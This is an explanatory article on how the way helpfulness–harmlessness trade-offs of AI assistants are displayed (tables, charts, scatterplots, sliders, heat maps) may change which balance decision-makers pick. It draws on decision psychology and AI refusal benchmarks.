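# How the display of AI trade-offs affects the choices people make between competing objectives

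## What a trade-off display shows

An AI system often cannot get better on one quality without getting worse on another. An assistant that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones, and a lending model that treats groups more equally may predict less accurately. Somebody then has to pick a balance, such as a developer deciding which version to release or a company deciding which model to buy. These people seldom study the systems' behaviour first-hand and instead look at a summary, which may be a paragraph, a table of percentages, a chart or a slider. Psychology, data visualisation research and, more recently, AI research all bear on whether the form of that summary changes the balance they pick. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in assistants, by changing only the display and counting which balance people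 choose, so most of the evidence has to come from other trade-offs.

### Four versions of an assistant

An *objective* is a quality by which people judge the options. *Helpfulness* is how well an assistant's answer serves the request, and *harmlessness* is how well the assistant avoids answers that could cause harm. In the invented example below, a developer has four versions of an assistant. Each version's helpfulness score is the share of harmless requests it answers well, and its harmlessness score is the share of harmful requests it refuses.

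| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 90% |
| C | 70% | 95% |
| D | 75% | 85% |

Moving from A to B lowers helpfulness by 10 points and raises harmlessness by 10. This is a *trade-off*, which means that gaining on one objective requires losing on another. Moving from B to C lowers helpfulness by another 10 points but raises harmlessness by only 5.

D is different because B scores 5 points higher on both objectives. This makes D a *dominated option*, meaning that some other option matches or beats it on every objective and beats it on at least one. Only B dominates D, since A refuses fewer harmful requests than D does, and C answers fewer harmless ones well. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no other option dominates, here A, B and C. If the developer withdrew B, D would join the front, because membership depends on which other options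 are on the list.

To choose among A, B and C a person needs some view of how much each objective matters. The simplest way to write that down is a *weight*, the relative importance that a person's choice gives to an objective. Put a weight w, between 0 and 1, on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, and add up:

- A: 90w + 80(1 − w) = 80 + 10w
- B: 80w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 10w
- C: 70w + 95(1 − w) = 95 − 25w
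- D: 75w + 85(1 − w) = 85 − 10w

A beats B when 80 + 10w > 90 − 10w, which means w > 1/2. B beats C when 90 − 10w > 95 − 25w, which means w > 1/3. So A is best when w is above 1/2, B when w is between 1/3 and 1/2, and C when w is below 1/3. D scores 5 points less than B at every weight.

The same preference can be written as an *exchange rate*, the amount of one objective that a person will give up for one unit of another. Someone with weight w on helpfulness will give up at most (1 − w)/w points of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness. That is one point at w = 1/2, the rate for moving from A to B, and two points at w = 1/3, the rate for moving from B to C. Choosing B therefore shows only that a person's exchange rate is between one and two.

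The weighted sum is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose the developer adds a fifth version that scores 75% on helpfulness and 91% on refusals. No other version dominates it, yet no value of w makes it the best, because it lies below the straight line from B to C. Someone who wants the most helpful version with at least 91% refusals would still reasonably choose it. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a survey of methods for helping people choose among such options, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) warn that combining several objectives into one score may require simplifying assumptions of this kind and loses information that the person choosing could have used.

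Helpfulness and harmlessness are also percentages of different sets of requests, the first of harmless requests and the second of harmful ones. If 10 requests in every 1,000 are harmful, replacing A with B means 99 fewer good answers to harmless requests and one more refusal of a harmful one. The trade is therefore one to one in percentage points but 99 to one in requests. Neither figure is the true exchange rate, since a single harmful answer may or may not matter more than 99 unhelpful ones.

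Measured trade-offs can be as neat as the invented one. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) describes an instruction-based method for protecting models against harmful nudges in moral judgement. Across nine models, the method also made them less receptive to helpful nudges, and the two reductions were statistically indistinguishable from a one-to-one exchange. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between over-refusal (the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses) and harmful compliance (the share of harmful prompts that it answers with unsafe content).

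In their full results on one benchmark, OR-Bench, only two models are on the Pareto front, going by the point estimates. Qwen-2.5-32B refused 0.17% of harmless prompts and complied with none of the harmful ones, while Mistral-7B refused 0.04% and complied with 13.79%. Choosing Mistral would add 13.79 points of harmful compliance to avoid 0.13 points of over-refusal, a ratio of about 106 to 1, and few buyers would want that. The two findings are compatible because one comes from applying the same change to each model and the other from comparing models that different makers trained in different ways. A falling curve through several makers' products shows how those products compare, but the trade-off any one maker faces may be much milder or steeper.

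### The same scores in six formats

A *presentation format* is a way of showing a given set of options and scores. *Survey of Methods to Visualize Alternatives in Multiple Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Miettinen, 2014) describes about twenty graphical formats, including cartoon faces whose noses and eyebrows represent scores. Six simpler formats are enough for the four versions.

A trade-off can be described in a sentence: "Version A answers 90% of harmless requests well and refuses 80% of harmful ones; B answers 80% and refuses 90%; C, 70% and 95%; D, 75% and 85%." This includes all the data, but the reader has to remember eight numbers in an order the writer chose, and can easily miss that D is worse than B on both measures. Writers also tend to leave the numbers out. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in a 2026 summary that on cyber-related coding tests Claude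 Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. The reader learns the direction of the trade-off but not its exchange rate.

The table above makes single values easy to find and compare down a column. Checking whether one option dominates another takes more work, since the reader must compare two rows on both objectives. Calculating the exchange rate between the objectives requires subtraction and division. Miettinen reports a common conclusion in the literature that tables suit looking up exact values and graphs suit seeing relationships, but she also calls the evidence inconclusive.

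**A bar chart.** Each block here stands for 5 points.

```
A  helpfulness   ██████████████████  90
   harmlessness  ████████████████    80
B  helpfulness   ████████████████    80
   harmlessness  ██████████████████  90
C  helpfulness   ██████████████      70
   harmlessness  ███████████████████ 95
D  helpfulness   ███████████████     75
   harmlessness  █████████████████   85
```

Bar lengths are easy to compare when the bars are side by side, so the grouping matters. This chart groups the bars by version, which makes it easy to see which version is lopsided. Grouping them by objective would make it easy to see which version does best on each one, but neither grouping shows the exchange rate between objectives.

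A designer can also show the two objectives in different ways. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on making models refuse selectively, has a bar chart in which each bar's height shows the share of harmful requests refused. A bar changes from solid to hatched when over-refusal of harmless requests passes 10%, and the exact over-refusal rate is printed above it. A reader who looks only at the bars cannot tell 1% over-refusal from 9%, while 9% and 11% appear to belong to different categories.

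**A scatterplot with its Pareto front.** Each version becomes one point, and an asterisk marks the versions on the front.

```
harmlessness
 95 | C*
 90 |           B*
 85 |      D
 80 |                     A*
    +-------------------------
      70   75   80   85   90
           helpfulness
```

On this plot, readers who know to look for dominance can see it at a glance, because B lies above D and to its right. The slope of a line from one point to the next shows the exchange rate. The line falls more steeply from B to A than from C to B, so moving from A to B gains more harmlessness per point of helpfulness given up than moving from B to C does. Exact scores are harder to read. If the designer joins C, B and A with a line, readers may also wrongly assume that the developer has versions between those points.

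The best corner of a scatterplot depends on what its axes measure. The scatterplot in *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a safety evaluation built around national security in South Korea, has harmful compliance on one axis and over-refusal on the other, so the bottom left is best. No model in that evaluation had both less than 15% harmful compliance and less than 2% over-refusal.

A **parallel coordinates plot** has one vertical axis per objective and one line per option. In the sketch below, each letter represents an option, and its line would run straight between the letter's two positions.

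```
      helpfulness      harmlessness
 95                         C
 90        A                B
 85                         D
 80        B                A
 75        D
 70        C
```

With two objectives, there is a trade-off between two options if their lines cross. If one line stays above the other throughout, the upper option dominates the lower. B's line stays above D's, so B dominates D, even though D's line crosses those of A and C. Miettinen's rule that a dominated option's line intersects none of the others can therefore fail, and it is safer to check whether any single line lies wholly above the option's own.

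For two objectives, a scatterplot is simpler than a parallel coordinates plot. Parallel coordinates are more useful when there are more objectives, because a fifth objective needs only a fifth axis, whereas scatterplots for five objectives need ten panels, one for each pair. But the plot can become cluttered. Osika and colleagues point out that a problem with five objectives can produce hundreds of non-dominated options, and the lines are tangled even in their four-objective example about water reservoirs on the Nile.

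**A slider.** Suppose the user drags a handle to set w, and the screen shows whichever version is then best.

```
w = 0         1/3   1/2              1
    |----C-----|--B--|-------A-------|
```

The slider does the arithmetic for the user and makes it easy to get a feel for how a preference leads to a version, but it hides nearly everything else. In this design the user sees one version at a time and never sees D. B occupies a sixth of the track and A half of it, so a user who moves the handle without a strong preference is three times as likely to end on A as on B. If the handle starts in the middle, it starts exactly where A and B tie. A slider with one stop for each version would give B as much room as the others.

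### Where the two scores come from

The example starts with eight percentages already supplied, but in a real evaluation somebody has to decide which requests to send, what counts as a good or a harmful answer, and who or what grades the answers.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, built 115 sets of requests. Each set states one task in a benign, a malicious and an ambiguous ("dual-use") version, with four rewordings of the ambiguous one. They collected answers from 20 language models. One of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded all the answers, including its own. It gave each answer a helpfulness grade from 1 to 4, ignoring safety, and a harm grade from 0 to 3 for severity. The researchers converted the helpfulness grade to a number between 0 and 1, reduced the harm grade to safe or unsafe, and multiplied the two to get what they call utility, so an unsafe answer scores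 zero however helpful it was.

That multiplication builds in a view about the balance, because no amount of helpfulness within a single answer can make up for crossing the line into harm. The yes-or-no step builds in another, because it counts all unsafe answers alike, however severe. The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. By average utility over all three kinds of request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied for second place at 0.50. By worst-case utility, which takes the lower of the benign and dual-use scores in each set, it scored 0.52 and fell behind Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Mistral Medium 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A buyer's shortlist would therefore differ depending on which of the two measures they saw.

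Uppaal and colleagues had four people score answers to 120 of the prompts and compared their scores with the automated grader's. On harm overall, the grader's scores differed from the human average by about as much as a single person's did (0.38 against 0.36 on the four-step scale). On the ambiguous requests, where the objectives are hardest to balance, the grader's scores differed by more than a single person's (0.78 against 0.56), and it tended to rate harm lower than people did.

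Al Hasan and Biswas found the same problem with a simpler scheme, in which a judge model sorts each answer into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Two judges from different model families agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The choice of test prompts changes the figures even more. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 29.71% of harmful prompts on OR-Bench and 0.22% on ToxiGen, a collection focused on hate speech. A chart that shows both objectives as equally precise points or bars hides how much less reliable the harmful compliance figures are.

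Developers also choose how to present trade-offs in their own documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports separate tests for harmful and benign requests, so readers who want to weigh one against the other must do so themselves. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 has standard and higher-difficulty versions of both tests, so Anthropic can report two figures for the same objective and the same model. Anthropic's older *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports a success rate for harmful requests (98.76% harmless responses for Opus 4.1, against 97.27% for Opus 4) but a refusal rate for benign requests, where lower is better. Converting one figure so that both measure successes or both measure failures would leave the facts the same, but might affect how much weight readers give it.

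### Same information, different choice

Some of the six formats differ only in how they look, while others differ in what a reader can learn from them. Larkin and Simon (1987) drew this distinction in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Two displays are *informationally equivalent* when a reader can infer the same things from both. They are *computationally equivalent* when, in addition, the same inferences are quick and easy to make from both. Their example was a set of points shown first as a table of coordinates and then on a graph. Both contain the same information, but people readily recognise a smooth curve or a peak only on the graph.

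By this test, the sentence, the table and the labelled bar chart above are informationally equivalent. The scatterplot and the parallel coordinates plot are too, if readers can recover the exact scores, which a small printed chart without labels may not allow. The slider fails the test because no position of the handle reveals D. A table of request counts instead of percentages would also fail, unless the reader also knew how many requests of each kind there were. The hatched bars in *C-ΔΘ* pass because the figures are printed, but they make one objective much quicker to take in than the other.

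Larkin and Simon add that how easy a diagram is to use depends on the reader as well as the drawing. People who have never learned how to read a diagram get little from it, and Larkin and Simon used this to explain why some physics students refuse to draw one. A Pareto plot helps readers who know that "up and to the right" means better on both objectives, but others may see only four dots.

A *format effect* is a change in judgement or choice caused by the presentation format alone. Suppose 30% of people shown the table pick C, compared with 45% of people shown the scatterplot, and the two groups differ in nothing else. C's *choice share*, the percentage of people who pick it, is 15 percentage points higher with the scatterplot because of a format effect. If the second group had used the slider instead, the missing information about D could just as well have caused the difference.

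The example gives no grounds for calling the 15 points a bias, because each of A, B and C is best for some weight and the scores don't determine what the weight should be. Miettinen notes that the options on the front are equally good mathematically, and that choosing among them takes a person with preferences. But people who care only about these two scores have no reason to choose D when B is available, so a format that leads more of them to D makes their choices worse. Misreading a number is also a mistake, as is choosing A after sincerely saying that refusing harmful requests matters twice as much as answering harmless ones.

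A shift from B to C is harder to judge. If a person had already settled how to weigh the objectives, and B and C were not nearly tied under that weighting, then at most one of their two choices followed it. The shift alone does not show which one, because the table may have obscured how much C gains or the plot may have exaggerated it. Many people may also have had no settled weighting. Osika and colleagues cite research suggesting that preferences depend on context and that people often work them out only when they have to choose. If so, people form their weighting partly from the display, and there may be no earlier preference, independent of format, that would make their choice wrong.

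## Psychological theories of how a display changes the weight of an objective

Psychologists use the term *constructed preference* for a preference that someone works out while choosing. Paul Slovic set out the idea in the 1990s, drawing on gambling experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein had begun decades earlier. They offered people one bet with a high chance of a modest win and another with a low chance of a larger win. Many people chose the first bet but asked a higher price to sell the second. If they had been relying on a fixed ranking of the two bets, they would have favored the same bet both times.

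John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson worked out how people might build such a preference. People know several ways of deciding. One is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Another is to drop every option that fails a cutoff on the most important objective, then repeat with the next objective. Which one they use depends partly on how much effort it takes, and a display can change that effort. A developer who adds up the scores with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness picks version A, but would pick B by first dropping every version below 90% harmlessness and then taking the most helpful one left.

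In *Position*, a paper about the human judgements that developers use to train language models, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish constructed preferences from *non-attitudes*, which are answers from people who have no view at all. They would say that someone who picks one answer over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which is still worth knowing. They also expect preferences to be fairly stable when one answer is clearly better. For the four versions, this suggests that a display should affect the choice between B and D less than the choice among A, B and C, and that it should most affect people who have never thought about the balance. It doesn't indicate which version a display would lead more people to choose.

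### The additive value model

More specific theories do predict a direction. They are easiest to compare using the *additive value model*, a more general form of the weighted sum in the previous section:

V = w · u(h) + (1 − w) · v(s)

Here h is the helpfulness score, s is the harmlessness score and w is the weight on helpfulness. The functions u and v convert each score into how good it seems to the person. The earlier calculation left them out, which amounts to assuming that every percentage point seems equally good. A display can change w, u or v. It can also lead people to use a cutoff instead of adding up these values, and then the model no longer describes what they do.

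Researchers cannot always tell from choices alone whether a display changed people's weights or their perception of the options. Suppose a display makes every difference in harmlessness look k times as large. Someone whose weight on helpfulness is w will then choose exactly as if it were w / (w + k(1 − w)). With k = 1.5, a person with a weight of 0.55 who would otherwise pick A acts as if the weight were about 0.45 and picks B. Researchers often call this a change in weight, although the person's view of what matters may not have changed.

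A display that enlarges some differences in harmlessness more than others can be easier to detect than one that enlarges them all equally. Equal enlargement moves the boundaries between A, B and C together, and B is still best at some weight, whereas unequal enlargement can leave no weight at which B is best.

### Choosing an option or filling in a number

According to the theory of *contingent weighting*, the weight people give an objective depends on what they are asked to do with the options. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) compared choice with *matching* in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a chapter first published as an article in 1988. In a matching task the experimenter leaves one score blank, and people fill in the value that would make two options equally good.

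In a well-known problem, people considered two road-safety programmes. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of the people who chose between them took the programme with fewer casualties. Other people were instead asked to fill in a missing figure so that the two programmes were equally attractive, and nearly all of them gave answers implying that the cheaper programme was better. The usual explanation is that people who choose can rely on a simple argument, "take the one that is better on what matters most", while people who fill in a number have to work out how much of one thing is worth how much of the other. The more important, or *prominent*, objective therefore gets more weight when people choose than when they fill in a figure.

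The same thing could happen with A and B. Suppose a developer who considers harmlessness the more important objective is asked how helpful B would need to be to equal A, and answers 82%. The developer is then willing to give up 8 points of helpfulness for 10 of harmlessness, which corresponds to w = 0.56, so the real B, at 80%, is slightly worse than A. But if asked only to choose between the two, the same developer may pick B because it refuses more harmful requests, as if w were below 1/2. In the model, only w has changed, since both scores look as good as they did before.

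*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) extended the result to other tasks. People gave the prominent attribute more weight when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one than when they did matching tasks or stated equivalent amounts of money. When they rated options, the weight fell in between.

Contingent weighting suggests that, on an AI dashboard, a table with a "select" button beside each version would favour the prominent objective more than a slider on which users set an exchange rate. But users do different tasks on the two screens, so a difference in results would not be due to format alone. If the task is to pick a version, whether from a table or a bar chart, the theory gives no reason to expect different choices.

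Another difficulty is that changing the task often changes whether people see the options together or separately. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, participants either chose a gamble or set a selling price, and saw the gambles either in pairs or separately. They preferred the low-variance gambles when they saw them in pairs and the high-variance gambles when they saw them separately, whether they were choosing or pricing. An experiment comparing two ways of answering should therefore keep the number of options on the screen the same. The finding doesn't refute contingent weighting, which concerns matching more than pricing.

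### One at a time or side by side

According to the *evaluability hypothesis*, the number of options on the screen matters because some attributes are hard to evaluate, meaning that people don't know whether a given value is good or bad without something to compare it with. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among those who saw only one, offers were higher for the one that looked new.

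Hsee argues that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everybody knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who saw one dictionary had little except the cover to judge it by. Seeing both dictionaries helped students judge the number of entries, so they gave it more weight. The comparison helped much less with the cover, which they could already judge.

A second experiment involved two candidates for a programming job. One had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. A later review, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), gives the average salary offers. When participants saw the candidates side by side, they offered the more experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200. When they saw the candidates separately,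 they offered the more experienced one $26,800 and the other $32,700. Participants also rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, on a scale from 1 to 4. Grades scored 3.7 and programming experience 2.1.

The strongest test varied evaluability directly. Hsee asked 202 students to price two CD changers, one with better sound (0.003% distortion) and one that held more discs (20 instead of 5). Hsee told all the students that lower distortion was better, but told only half of them that distortion in most changers ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

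| What students knew | How they saw the changers | Better sound | More discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No range | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| No range | One at a time | $212 | $256 |
| Range | Side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Range | One at a time | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared once students knew the range. In another experiment, with televisions, Hsee produced a reversal by explaining that an obscure "warranty" rating was a number of months. Neither explanation should have changed which attribute people considered more important, so Hsee argues that prominence cannot account for these results.

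In the additive model, a hard-to-evaluate score has a nearly flat v, so good and bad values seem about equally good. Hsee and colleagues measured the shape of v by asking 294 students to rate, from 0 to 10, an applicant with a score on a fictional exam. Without background information, the average rating rose only from 5.13 for a score of 1,100 to 5.84 for 1,400. When students knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the average rating rose from 3.04 to 8.30. When they knew only that the average score was 1,250, it rose from 4.56 to 6.84, and about three quarters of that rise came between 1,200 and 1,300.

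Suppose a buyer reads about each version of the assistant on a separate page. The buyer can tell that 90% helpfulness is better than 70%, but has no idea whether refusing 80% of harmful requests is good, so helpfulness dominates and A looks best. In a table the buyer can see that 80% is the lowest refusal rate of the four, so B and C should gain. If refusal rates are familiar and helpfulness scores are obscure, the prediction reverses. A researcher would therefore have to measure how evaluable each measure is to the people concerned, perhaps with Hsee's four-point question. The slider from the previous section falls between separate pages and a table, because users see one version at a time but can remember the last one.

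People can rate a dominated option highly when they see it alone. Hsee (1998) found that people judging dinner sets separately rated a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw the sets side by side. Version D has no comparable advantage, since B is better on both scores. The theory predicts that D may seem nearly as good as B when they appear on separate pages. For D to seem better, its page would need another attraction that is easy to judge, or B's page would need an obvious flaw.

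The experiments asked students about imaginary purchases. In each of Hsee's four 1996 experiments, the overall reversal was statistically clear, but one half of it was weaker, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.12. Comparing ratings from separate groups is also risky. In one demonstration, one group rated the number 9 as larger than a separate group rated 221, and a later replication traced this to the rating scale. Hsee used dollar amounts, which are less prone to this problem.

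Most of the evidence also comes from pairs of options. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed the preference reversal in two studies. This matters for the four versions because an inferior option such as D can shift choices between the others.

Comparing options side by side uses more information than evaluating each one alone, but Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either method is reliable. A buyer looking at a comparison table may pay for a 5-point difference that they would not notice in use, because the comparison makes it look important. The table helps if it shows the buyer something important that they had overlooked.

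### Scales and ranges

People can also misjudge a familiar number because of its unit. American car makers state fuel efficiency in miles per gallon. A given gain in miles per gallon saves less fuel in a car that is already more efficient, but people tend to assume it saves the same amount in any car. Over 10,000 miles, going from 12 to 14 miles per gallon saves 119 gallons, while going from 28 to 40 saves 107.

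In the experiment that gave the *miles-per-gallon illusion* its name, people chose which half of a town's fleet to replace to save the most fuel. They could raise 100 vehicles from 15 to 19 miles per gallon, or another 100 from 34 to 44. The first plan saves about twice as much. Of the people who saw only miles per gallon, 25% chose it, compared with 64% of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles. The extra figures could be calculated from miles per gallon, so they made the comparison easier without adding information. Gamliel (2015) found a related mistake when people compared cars by averaging city and highway figures. They chose the less efficient car about 70% of the time, and showing gallons per mile reduced the error.

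Harmlessness scores have a similar problem. All three rows below describe the same versions, and a failure is any harmful request that a version does not refuse.

| Measure of harmlessness | A | B | C | A to B | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 80% | 90% | 95% | up 10 points | up 5 points |
| Failure rate | 20% | 10% | 5% | halved | halved |
| Harmful requests per failure | 5 | 10 | 20 | up 5 | up 10 |

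The gain from B to C looks smaller than the gain from A to B when the display shows refusal rates, equal when it shows failure rates (at least to readers who think in ratios), and bigger when it shows requests per failure. *Comparing two tiny giants or two huge dwarfs?* uses the term "number size framing" for preference reversals that come from the size of the numbers.

The additive model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader values each halving equally, and the first is still worth 10 points. C's harmlessness then counts as 100 instead of 95. A is best when w is above 1/2, C is best when it is below 1/2, and B is never better than both. Every reader with a weight between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore switches from B to C. This is a bend in v because the second step has doubled in value while the first has stayed the same.

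Whether C should get the extra credit depends on how harm happens. If each harmful answer does the same damage, moving from A to B prevents 10 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and moving from B to C prevents 5, so the second halving is worth half as much. But if an attacker keeps trying until one request succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the average number of attempts is 5 for A, 10 for B and 20 for C, so requests per failure is the more useful measure. Unlike the town with its fleet, the developer has not stated a goal that settles which unit is right.

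Calling something a failure also changes the tone. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. If more people chose C when a dashboard switched from refusals to failures, the cause might be the negative word rather than the ratios. Showing the numbers under a neutral heading would help separate the two explanations.

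Multiplying all the values on a scale by the same number can change people's preferences, even though the ratios stay the same. Burson, Larrick and Lynch (2009), in *Six of One, Half Dozen of the Other*, offered 106 students two film-rental plans. The cheaper plan added 7 new films a week for $10 a month, and the more expensive one added 9 for $12. Only 33% preferred the more expensive plan, but 56% did when the same plans were described by films per year (364 and 468). The explanation is that people look at the difference between the numbers and adjust too little for the size of the scale, so a difference of 104 seems larger than a difference of 2.

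The students also compared phone plans, and the effect was larger. One plan dropped fewer calls and the other cost less. When dropped calls were given per 100 and prices per year, 53% preferred the cheap plan and 31% the reliable one. When dropped calls were given per 1,000 and prices per month, 23% preferred the cheap plan and 69% the reliable one. In a separate pricing study, people would pay $2.35 more for an above-average film plan than for a below-average one when the unit was weeks, and $4.99 more when it was years.

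This predicts that, among the four versions, stating harmlessness as 200, 100 and 50 failures per 1,000 harmful requests while leaving helpfulness as a percentage would favour B and C. Like the factor k in the model, this change of scale multiplies every harmlessness difference by the same amount.

*Range effects* are changes in how large a difference seems, depending on the range in which the values fall. Hsee and colleagues argue that the difference between test scores of 590 and 610 seems larger if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800. Similarly, the gap between B and C in harmlessness fills a third of an axis that runs from 80% to 95%, but only a twentieth of one that runs from 0% to 100%. If charting software stretches both axes to fit the data, the 15-point spread in harmlessness takes up as much room as the 20-point spread in helpfulness, so a harmlessness point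 looks a third larger than a helpfulness point. A reader who gave helpfulness a weight of 0.55 and judged by distance alone would then switch from A to B.

Familiarity limits this effect. Hsee and colleagues cite an experiment by Beattie and Baron in which changing the range affected only judgements of unfamiliar things. An engineer who works with refusal rates every day should therefore be less influenced by the range than a first-time buyer.

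It is less clear that being good with numbers offers the same protection. Burson and colleagues suggest that scale changes probably affect less numerate people more, but they did not test this. *Ratio Bias and Policy Preferences* (2021), a survey experiment on education and taxes, found that writing the same number in equivalent ways shifted political preferences, largely regardless of how well people used numbers. Critics of earlier ratio-bias experiments have pointed out that participants usually had little or no money at stake. A company choosing a model has more reason to check the arithmetic, but arithmetic can't determine how much a halving is worth to it.

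### Reading values and noticing shapes

Even when the units stay the same, a chart changes what people can do easily. In 1991, Iris Vessey published her theory of *cognitive fit* to try to explain why tables worked better in some studies and graphs in others. She argued that when a display doesn't match the task, people have to translate one into the other, which takes time and causes mistakes. On her account, this is why the usual advice to use tables for exact values and graphs for relationships holds.

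A table makes it easy to see which versions refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, while a scatterplot makes it easy to see where further gains in harmlessness start to reduce helpfulness more. Choosing a balance can involve both. Someone who uses the table to find the most helpful version that refuses at least 90% of harmful requests will choose B. Someone using the scatterplot might also choose B, because the line bends there. The two displays could therefore produce the same choice shares through different reasoning, and a researcher who only counted choices would miss the difference.

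Cognitive fit theory concerns speed and accuracy, so it doesn't directly predict how a display changes the weight w. It can explain why people switch from adding up to using a cutoff, or why they misread a score. Miettinen's survey found the evidence on tables and graphs inconclusive, which is a reason not to expect a large effect from that distinction alone.

*Visual salience* is how strongly something attracts the eye. People may give more weight to an objective if they look at its scores sooner or longer. *Qualitatively Coherent Representation Makes Decision-Making Easier with Binary-Colored Multi-Attribute Tables* (Morii, Ideno and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier work by Sirkka Jarvenpaa that compared bar charts with numbers. People looked up information according to each attribute's importance when they saw numbers, but followed what stood out visually when they saw bar charts. Their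 final decisions also differed between the two formats, although the underlying values were identical.

Morii and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 17 students who chose among audio players in tables of black and white cells. Students decided faster when black always meant "better" than when it always meant "larger", which is good for battery life but bad for price. They concentrated on the better values when those were black, but paid too little attention to them when they were white. This is good evidence that colour directs attention, but the group was small and the main results concern eye movements and speed, so the study doesn't establish how far attention changes the weight people give an objective.

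For the assistant, the theory predicts that colouring the harmlessness column would lower w and favour B or C. The effect of showing failure rates as bars is harder to predict. A has the longest bar because it fails most often. If the long bar draws attention to those failures, A should lose support, but if readers take a long bar to mean a good score, A should gain support. Salience should also matter less here than in Morii's tables of 25 cells, because people can easily read all eight scores for the four versions.

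### Where the theories predict opposite results

Suppose buyers consider helpfulness the most important objective and find harmlessness hard to judge. On a broad reading of the prominence effect, side-by-side comparison favours the more important objective, so moving from separate pages to a table should increase the weight of helpfulness and benefit A. Evaluability predicts instead that harmlessness gains weight, which would benefit B and C. Hsee's results with CD changers and televisions support evaluability, but nobody seems to have run the comparison with scores for AI models. One way to do so would be to add the usual market range of refusal rates to every page. If evaluability is responsible, this should shrink the difference between the two displays, whereas the prominence effect gives no reason to expect that.

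The theories also make different predictions about changes of unit. The Jury Expert, a magazine about trial practice, describes one group of findings in which people judge numbers by relative differences, and another in which multiplying a scale has an effect even though the relative differences stay the same. If people attend only to ratios, changing failure rates of 20%, 10% and 5% to 200, 100 and 50 per 1,000 should have no effect. If they attend to the size of the differences, harmlessness should gain weight, as reliability did in the phone-plan experiment. Changing refusal rates of 80%, 90% and 95% to failure rates of 20%, 10% and 5% reverses the predictions, because the ratios change while the differences stay at 10 and 5 points. A dashboard that replaced "90% refused" with "100 failures per 1,000" would make both changes at once, so either explanation could account for a shift towards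 C.

Showing the full scale from 0% to 100% could also either raise or lower the weight of an objective. Burson and colleagues expect a graph of the whole range to weaken the effect of an inflated unit, which would reduce the weight of an objective measured per 1,000. But for a buyer who sees one version at a time and doesn't know what a good refusal rate is, evaluability predicts that information about the range makes harmlessness count for more. The same axis could therefore move an experienced buyer with a table towards A and a new buyer with a single page towards C.

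## Laboratory comparisons of tables, charts and Pareto plots

The theories predict changes in which balance people pick, but researchers who compare tables with charts in the laboratory have mostly measured how well people understand the options, how long they take to decide, or how satisfied they are with the display. A display can change any of these without changing the choice. For example, a developer might take two minutes to choose B with the table and one minute to choose it with the scatterplot, and might enjoy the scatterplot more.

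Oral, Chawla and colleagues (2023), in *From Information to Choice*, divide a decision into exploring the information, generating options and selecting one. They think it fair to assume that any good visualisation helps with exploring, but ask how far visualisations help with the other two stages. Many of the experiments below also leave this question open, because they show that people read one display better than another but not whether they choose differently.

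### Searching among many good options

In *A comparison of representations for discrete multi-criteria decision problems*, Gettinger, Kiesling and colleagues (2012) asked people to find their favourite among many options, all on the Pareto front. Decision-support software showed the options in a table, a parallel coordinates plot or a heat map (a table with shades in place of numbers). The problems varied in complexity. The researchers recorded how people searched, how good their final choices were, how well they understood the problem and what they thought of the software. Several weeks later, the participants evaluated the options again.

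A heat map of the four versions could look like this, with darker shades for better scores.

```
     helpfulness   harmlessness
A       ████           ░░░░
B       ▓▓▓▓           ▓▓▓▓
C       ░░░░           ████
D       ▒▒▒▒           ▒▒▒▒
```

B is darker than D in both columns, so a reader can see that B is better on both objectives without comparing any numbers. But the 5-point gain in helpfulness from D to B and the 10-point gain from B to A both appear as a single step in shade. With only four shades, the heat map shows how the versions rank on each objective, but not how much of one objective is given up for a gain in the other.

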